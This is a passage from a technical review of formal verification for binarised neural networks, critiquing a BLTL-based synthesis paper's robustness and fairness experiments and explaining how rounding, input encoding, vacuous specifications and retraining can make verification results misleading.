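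They report no exact check of the final networks either, though one was feasible. The decision-diagram tool in Zhang and colleagues' *BNNQuanalyst* (2023) could already handle a 100-50-10 network, the same architecture as R2. At distance 4, building the diagrams took an average of 9.4 seconds per image with 39 parallel workers, or about two minutes with one. Fu Song is an author of both papers. The more recent solver in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* is another option, and would also produce a checkable proof for each robust case. Narodytska and colleagues combine training with verification differently, by using an architecture and training procedure that make the finished network easier for a SAT solver to analyse.

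The exact counts in *BNNQuanalyst* also suggest that R1, R2 and R3 were unusually fragile before synthesis. In three ordinary 100-bit MNIST networks, an average of 13 to 27 per cent of all neighbours within distances 2 to 4 received a different label. For R1, R2 and R3, the rates were 42 to 51 per cent before synthesis and 22 to 41 per cent after it. The comparison is rough because the networks, training and images differed, but it gives little reason to think that the synthesised networks are more robust than ordinary ones.

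The experiment also lacks a control that would show how much of the improvement came from the solver's pairs. The synthesised networks received extra training, and their block training included vectors close to the image used in the test. A fair comparison would give the original network the same amount of extra training, with the 100 neighbours added to its data under the original image's label.

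Each synthesised network targets one image at one distance. The results don't show whether a single network could become more robust around all 30 images, which is closer to what a user would need.

### Fairness on UCI Adult

The fairness experiment used the UCI Adult income dataset. Tao and colleagues trained three networks, F1 (66-32-2), F2 (66-20-2) and F3 (66-32-20-2). They selected 1,000 people from the training data for F1 and F2, and 200 for F3. For each person, they changed either sex or race and added an equation requiring the same output for both versions.

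The fairness score is the percentage of people in the test set whose prediction stays the same when the sensitive attribute changes.

| Network and attribute | Fairness before (%) | Fairness after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Synthesis time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, sex | 92.91 | 99.94 | 80.12 | 74.53 | 241.67 |
| F1, race | 92.92 | 100 | 80.12 | 74.54 | 216.46 |
| F2, sex | 95.68 | 97.83 | 79.88 | 75.71 | 215.61 |
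| F2, race | 94.64 | 98.47 | 79.88 | 75.18 | 212.46 |
| F3, sex | 89.67 | 99.83 | 78.13 | 74.48 | 90.39 |
| F3, race | 89.16 | 98.27 | 78.13 | 74.09 | 95.75 |

(The paper prints 79.88 per cent as F3's original accuracy in the row for race. That is F2's figure, and its list of the original networks gives 78.13 for F3.)

These improvements are larger in practical terms than the robustness results. With F1, changing a person's sex altered the prediction for roughly 640 of the about 9,000 people in the test set before synthesis, and for about five afterwards. The scores come from people outside the specification, so the effect extended beyond the listed pairs.

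The accuracy figures suggest that the six synthesised networks may instead have become fairer largely by using little of their input, as the solver's trivial solutions do. About three quarters of the people in UCI Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted "low income" for everyone would be about 75 per cent accurate and have a fairness score of 100 per cent. The synthesised networks have accuracies between 74.09 and 75.71 per cent. Tao and colleagues do not report how many high earners each network identifies, which we would need to know to test this explanation.

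### Architectures proposed by the tool

In the last experiment, the tool also proposed the number and widths of the blocks. Tao and colleagues selected 200 people and formed pairs (a_i, b_i) that differ only in sex or only in race. They used the specification

F(⋀ x_i = y_i) ∧ (⋀(x_i = ▷²a_i ∧ y_i = ▷²b_i) ∨ ⋀(x_i = ▷³a_i ∧ y_i = ▷³b_i)),

where ⋀ joins the constraints for all 200 pairs with "and", and x_i and y_i stand for the unknown outputs. For each attribute, they took the first two solutions that the search found.

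| Attribute | Architecture | Input-output pairs | Accuracy (%) | Fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 66-10-10-2 | 1,117 | 74.38 | 99.51 |
| Sex | 66-8-2 | 559 | 74.69 | 99.72 |
| Race | 66-9-8-2 | 952 | 74.38 | 94.59 |
| Race | 66-8-2 | 567 | 74.13 | 99.71 |

The accuracies are again close to those of a constant prediction. The 66-9-8-2 network's fairness score for race is about the same as F2's before synthesis, which was 94.64 per cent.

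The specification gives little guidance on which architecture to use. It already lists depths of two and three blocks, so the search only chose between them. The tool set each width according to the largest vectors in the solver's solution, so the widths of eight, nine and ten bits reflect the particular numbers the solver happened to choose. Fairness does not require those widths, because a first block that sent every input to the same one-bit vector would also satisfy all the equations.

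### The idle temporal operator

Deleting the F from this specification leaves an equivalent formula. The constraints x_i = y_i contain no placeholders, so their truth values are the same at every block. If they hold at some block, they also hold at position 0.

The choice between two and three blocks is also logically redundant. Two vectors that are equal after two blocks remain equal after any third block, so the ▷² alternative implies the ▷³ alternative, and the whole specification reduces to the equations ▷³a_i = ▷³b_i. The "or" affects only the search, which introduces two block variables on one branch and three on the other.

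The specifications for the other two experiments are lists of equations joined by "and", with no temporal operators, so the tableau never has to choose between disjuncts or backtrack. An engineer could write the same equations directly for the solver, without BLTL. The experiments therefore test the integer encoding and the training procedure, but not the logic's ability to describe individual blocks. In the small example (▷10 = 01) ∧ F(▷10 = 10), by contrast, the F operator forces the search to add a second block.

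Tao and colleagues leave for future work both properties that relate intermediate blocks and networks that use more than one bit per value. A limited search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no later paper that uses BLTL. It did not cover citation indexes or a full list of the authors' later publications, so it could have missed one.

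## What a passed or failed check says about behaviour

A pass shows that the functions f_0, …, f_(n−1), in that order, satisfy the formula for the vectors that the check covered, whether those are a list or all vectors of a given width. To apply this result to a deployed classifier, an engineer also has to know that the device computes exactly these functions, that real data reach it as vectors that the check covered, that the formula expresses the intended behaviour, and that nobody has changed the network since the check.

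### When rounding changes a letter

The conversion from batch normalisation to an integer threshold is correct in exact arithmetic, but deployed software often computes batch normalisation in floating point. The rounding error is usually harmless because a neuron only compares a count with a whole number. It matters when the real-valued threshold τ is extremely close to a sum that the inputs can produce.

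Suppose a neuron has three inputs, weights (+1, +1, +1), α = 0.1, β = −0.3, σ = 1 and μ = c = 0. Then τ = 3, so the neuron should output +1 only when all three inputs are +1. The common 32-bit single-precision format cannot represent 0.1 or 0.3 exactly and stores about 0.10000000149 and 0.30000001192 instead. The table shows the result when all three inputs are +1 (s = 3).

| Arithmetic | z = αs + β | Output |
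|---|---|---|
| Exact, with 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 | +1 |
| Exact, with the stored values | −7.5 × 10^−9 | −1 |
| Single precision, rounding after each operation | 0 | +1 |
| Single precision, multiplying and adding in one step | −7.5 × 10^−9 | −1 |

The last row describes an instruction, common on modern processors, that multiplies and adds but rounds only once. If the output in this row is −1, it is −1 for every input, so the neuron computes either AND or a constant, depending on the processor. A conversion program that reads the stored values in double precision gets a threshold of four agreements when only three are possible, so it checks the constant version. We then can't infer anything from the result about a device that computes AND.

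A missing constant can have the same effect. Batch normalisation software adds a small number to the variance before taking the square root; *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* uses 10^−5. For a neuron with three inputs, variance 1, α = 1, β = −1 and μ = c = 0, the correct τ is about 1.000005, so the neuron needs three agreements. If the conversion program omits the added number, τ is 1 and two agreements are enough.

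An engineer can find the neurons whose output rounding could change by measuring the distance from each τ to the nearest possible sum. Possible sums are two apart, so this distance is at most 1 for a τ within their range. In the two-block network the sums are −2, 0 and 2 and every τ is 1 or −1, so ordinary rounding cannot change any neuron's output. A better solution is to deploy the integer thresholds, as FPGA designs often do, so that the checker and the device use the same numbers. Single precision adds values of −1 and +1 exactly, in any order, as long as the totals stay below 2^24, so the counting step adds no rounding error.

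For networks with real-valued activations, there is direct evidence that rounding can invalidate a pass. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in theory but computes in floating point. They took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images it had certified as robust and dimmed each one until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image on which the network was least confident, and added tiny random changes until a real implementation gave a different label. Across five implementations of the same networks, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Successes ranged from 1 of 32 MNIST images on one implementation to 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images on another, which used a faster but less accurate convolution method.

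The result of 82 in 320 shows that an attacker who can choose the inputs can find errors. It is not the error rate of ordinary passes, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of the certified region. They suggest BNNs as one remedy, since BNNs can be verified exactly. The AND neuron above shows that exact verification depends on how the device handles batch normalisation.

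Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in real arithmetic and still fail to bound the output that a device computes. One reason is that floating-point addition depends on order and precision. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They also built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested missed this. A neuron like the one in the table could act as the detector in a BNN. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding error, as a possible way to verify what the device computes.

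### From pixels to bits

A robustness check on a BNN usually counts changed bits, while the user cares about changes to an image. Suppose each pixel becomes 1 if its brightness is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and an image has four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.90. The network receives 0011. If each pixel's brightness can change by up to 0.05, only the two middle bits can flip, which gives four possible vectors. A check that allows at most one flipped bit misses the vector in which both flip. A check that allows up to two includes it, but also covers seven vectors that no permitted change can produce, and may fail because of one of those.

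The specification should therefore fix the bits that cannot change and leave the others free:

∀x ∈ B⁴. (x[1] = 0 ∧ x[4] = 1) → N(x) = N(0011).

This covers every permitted change in brightness exactly. The same method works with finer rounding. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* encodes only the levels a pixel can reach. With a step of 0.1, a pixel with value 0.32 that can change by up to 0.1 reaches levels 2, 3 and 4, which need two unknown bits. If the software also shrinks the image, as in Tao and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the engineer must first work out how changes in the original pixels affect the smaller image.

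Another approach, used by Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues (2023) in *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability*, is to compute the set of outputs that a BNN can produce from a continuous region of inputs. Their tool computes either the exact set or a larger set that contains it. With the larger set, a pass is still valid, but an apparent violation may not correspond to any actual input. They report that the method is more efficient and less conservative than the SMT-based method in Marabou, and that it can construct a complete set of counterexamples for an unsafe network. Analysing continuous inputs removes the gap between bits and pixels, but a first block with real-valued inputs also does real-number arithmetic, so rounding matters there too.

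### Consistent but wrong answers

Local robustness compares the label a network gives an image with the labels it gives nearby images. If the network labels an image of a 4 as a 9, and labels every nearby image as a 9 too, the image passes. Jia and Rinard also define robustness relative to the label the network gives the original image. A network can likewise pass an individual fairness check by giving two people the same wrong prediction.

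If the engineer knows the correct label, they can include it by replacing N(x) = N(u) with N(x) = ℓ, where ℓ is the output vector for that label. The original image is one of the permitted values of x, so the new formula requires the network to be both correct and robust. In one CIFAR-10 experiment in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, a network labelled 35.00 per cent of test images correctly, but only 22.55 per cent remained correct under every permitted change. Some of the 65 per cent it mislabelled could still have satisfied the original formula, which only requires the output to stay the same.

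### Changes after the check

Changing a single weight can invalidate a passed check. In the two-block network, the first output bit is 0 for every input. If retraining changes the weights of the first neuron in block 1 from (+1, −1) to (+1, +1), that neuron computes AND. On input 11, block 0 returns 11 and the first output bit becomes 1. Tao and colleagues' enhancement procedure ends with this kind of retraining, so a check run before retraining would not apply to the final network.

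Retraining can leave the blocks' Boolean functions unchanged, because the real-valued copies of the weights can change without any of them changing sign, and batch normalisation can change without moving an integer threshold. An engineer can compare the signs and thresholds before and after retraining, and the network needs a new check only if any of them differ. The earlier verdict also depends on the deployed software using fixed batch normalisation values. If the software recalculates the mean and variance for each batch of inputs, as in training, the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and a block no longer computes a fixed function of its own input.

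### Passes that mean nothing

Even when the device and the checker agree exactly, the formula may not meaningfully constrain the network. The following three formulas are true of the two-block network.

**Weak next at the last block.** An engineer wants every block that leaves 10 unchanged to be followed by one that turns it into 01, and writes

G((▷10 = 10) → X̄(▷10 = 01)).

Only block 1 leaves 10 unchanged, and no block follows it, so X̄ is true there and the formula passes without testing a next block. To detect this, the engineer can replace ▷10 = 01 with ⊥ and run the check again. The formula is still true, so the original pass did not depend on the constraint on the next block. More generally, once a formula is in negation normal form, replacing a constraint with ⊥ can never turn a false formula into a true one. If the formula still passes after the replacement, the result did not depend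 on that constraint. This is not always a mistake, since a disjunction needs only one true side, but it identifies a part of the formula that may need review.

**Placeholders past the end.** To require block 1 to leave block 0's output unchanged, the correct formula is ∀x ∈ B². ▷²x = ▷x. It is false, because block 0 returns 11 on input 11 and block 1 turns that into 00. Suppose the engineer adds an X to "move to block 1" and writes

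∀x ∈ B². X(▷²x = ▷x).

At position 1, ▷² applies block 1 and then the identity function, so the two sides are always equal and the formula is true of every two-block network with two-bit blocks. The ⊥ test does not detect this, because the constraint is needed but can never fail. The evaluator can catch it by warning whenever a placeholder has no block left to apply. The warning is harmless if the engineer deliberately wrote one formula for networks of different depths.

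A formula can pass because the signature lacks the vectors it quantifies over. In the 100-32-10 network, block 1 takes 32-bit vectors. If the signature contains only 100-bit images, any formula that begins ∀x ∈ B^32 is an empty conjunction and passes. The formula ∃x ∈ B^32. ⊤ tests for this, since it is false exactly when the signature has no 32-bit vectors.

A signature can also contain vectors of the right width but no useful combination of them. Suppose the first bit of the two-block network is the sensitive attribute and the signature contains only 00 and 11. These vectors differ in both bits, so no pair satisfies the premise of the fairness formula. The formula passes, although the network treats 00 and 10 differently. The engineer should check that at least one pair satisfies the premise:

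∃a, b ∈ B². ¬(e_1(a) = e_1(b)) ∧ e_2(a) = e_2(b).

Here there are no pairs to compare, so the fairness result gives no evidence about the network's behaviour. If there are some pairs, the engineer should report how many, because a pass on three pairs is much weaker evidence than a pass on 1,000.

Another test is to break the network on purpose. The two-block network has eight weights, and the next table shows how many single-weight changes make each formula fail when the thresholds stay the same.

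| Formula | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| The first output bit is always 0, ∀x ∈ B². e_1(▷²x) = 0 | 2 of 8 |
| The formula with weak next | 0 of 8 |
| The formula with a placeholder past the end | 0 of 8 |
| Fairness, with only 00 and 11 in the signature | 0 of 8 |

The first formula detects two of the eight changes, which is enough to show that it constrains the network's behaviour. The other six leave the first output bit at 0, so the formula is right to pass. When a formula detects no changes, that is a reason to try one designed to break the intended property. For example, exchanging the two neurons in block 0 makes it return 10 on input 10. Block 1 then also returns 10 instead of 01, and the formula with weak next fails. That formula can therefore detect a fault, but checking the original network did not test it. For robustness and fairness, the broken network should copy the changed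 or sensitive bit to its output. A network with a constant output would be a poor choice because it satisfies both properties.

### A failure that no input can cause

A failed check can mislead as well. Suppose the specification is that block 1 never sets its first output bit:

∀x ∈ B². X(e_1(▷x) = 0).

The check fails at x = 10 because block 1 returns 10. The function f_1 does violate the specification there, but block 0 never returns 10, so no network input can produce the failure.

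To restrict the property to reachable vectors, the engineer starts at the network's input:

∀x ∈ B². e_1(▷²x) = 0.

Now x passes through block 0 first, and the formula is true. If the engineer wants to keep the internal vector as a separate variable, an equivalent formula is

∀y ∈ B². (∃x ∈ B². ▷x = y) → X(e_1(▷y) = 0).

A SAT solver can check this in one query, even though it seems to mix ∀ and ∃. A counterexample is a pair x, y where block 0 turns x into y and block 1 sets its first bit when given y. With direct evaluation, the second version needs the internal vectors in the signature, and omitting them could create another empty pass.

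A vector that some input can produce may still be unreachable from realistic data. Block 1 of the 100-32-10 network can receive about 4.3 billion different vectors. The 70,000 images in MNIST can produce at most 70,000 of them, or 0.0016 per cent. A solver may therefore find an input that looks like random noise. That failure is serious if an attacker controls the input, but it may matter less if the input comes from a trusted camera.

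The stronger property is still useful when someone plans to reuse block 1 in another network or replace block 0. Tao and colleagues point out that training blocks separately makes them reusable. If the replacement for block 0 has the same two neurons in the opposite order, it returns 10 on inputs 01 and 10, and block 1 then sets its first output bit. A hardware fault that flips one bit between the blocks could have the same effect by turning 11 into 10. A check that covered only the vectors reachable through the original block 0 would miss both cases.

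It is also possible to divide the requirement between the blocks:

- Block 0 never returns 10: ∀x ∈ B². ▷x ≠ 10.
- Block 1 keeps its first output bit at 0 on every other vector: ∀x ∈ B². X(x = 10 ∨ e_1(▷x) = 0).

Both requirements hold, and together they imply that the network's first output bit is always 0. If block 0 is replaced, the new block only has to satisfy the first requirement, and block 1 does not need to be checked again.

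### Where specifications for internal blocks could come from

These examples are easy to write because the network is tiny and its neurons compute familiar functions. In a trained network, an internal bit has no assigned meaning. Training could have put the same neurons in any order, with the next block's weights reordered to match, or inverted any neuron's output and flipped the corresponding weights in the next block. For a block with 32 neurons, this gives 32! × 2^32, or about 10^45, ways to arrange the block without changing what the network does. A formula about "bit 7 of block 0" could be true in one arrangement and false in another.

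Tao and colleagues give no application for their one block-level formula and leave the subject to future work. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) leave internal states out of their specification language, saying they are not interested in reasoning about them, although the logic could easily include them.

The desired behaviour of the whole network is one promising source of specifications. The constraint ▷a = ▷b, which requires block 0 to return the same vector for a and b, keeps its truth value however the neurons are arranged. If a and b differ only in a sensitive attribute, it requires the first block to remove that difference. This is stronger than requiring equal outputs. Later blocks receive identical vectors, so retraining or replacing them cannot make the outputs differ. In the two-block network, block 0 returns the same vector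 for 01 and 10 but different vectors for 00 and 11, both of which block 1 then maps to 00.

Engineers could also look for patterns in a trained network and then check whether they always hold. Running the four inputs through block 0 suggests that its second output bit is 1 whenever its first is. Checking the formula ∀x ∈ B². e_1(▷x) ≤ e_2(▷x), which means that block 0 never returns 10, confirms this. A pattern found this way describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. It is most useful as a condition that a replacement block has to meet.

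A third possibility is to give a bit a meaning during training, for example by training it to indicate whether a digit contains a closed loop. A formula could then require the network never to output "1" when that bit is set. A pass would show only that the network meets this requirement. To find out how reliably the bit detects loops, the engineer would have to test it on labelled images.

### Block order and real time

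The positions in BLTL are blocks, so none of these specifications describes what happens from one input to the next. Suppose a network controls a heater, and a check proves that the network turns the heater on for every input whose "cold" bit is 1. This does not prove that the room will ever warm up, which also depends on the heater, the weather and what the sensor reports next.

Recurrent networks, which keep information from earlier inputs, have an order of layers and an order of time steps. Liang and colleagues call these the spatial and temporal directions. Their logic uses the temporal direction, so a position is a step in a sequence of inputs or outputs. An engineer writes one formula for the permitted input sequences and another for the required output sequences, and sets a maximum length. The model checker determines whether every permitted input sequence leads to an acceptable output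 sequence, or estimates the proportion that do.

A check can also fail because of how the end of a sequence is handled. Liang and colleagues treat any vector past the end as zero, and their X operator does not require a next position. If the outputs are the single numbers 1, 2, 3, the formula G(x ≤ Xx), where x is the current output and Xx the next one, is false even though the outputs never decrease, because the last comparison is 3 ≤ 0.

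When a network's outputs affect its later inputs, as with the heater, the check also needs a model of the environment. Hosseini and colleagues verify agents in this kind of closed loop. At each step, an agent observes the environment and chooses an action, and the environment moves to one of several possible next states. A specification passes only if it holds on every path that can result. It can require an agent to stay in a safe region forever, or to reach a target and remain there. They show that this problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps but undecidable in general when the specification has no time limit, which means no algorithm can settle every case. For unlimited time, they search for repeating paths or for a condition that every step preserves.

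Their method covers systems that a finite combination of linear inequalities can describe. A binarised neuron qualifies because it outputs 1 when at least θ inputs agree with their weights and 0 when at most θ − 1 agree. In principle, an engineer could therefore use the method to check a BNN's behaviour over time and use BLTL separately for requirements on its blocks.
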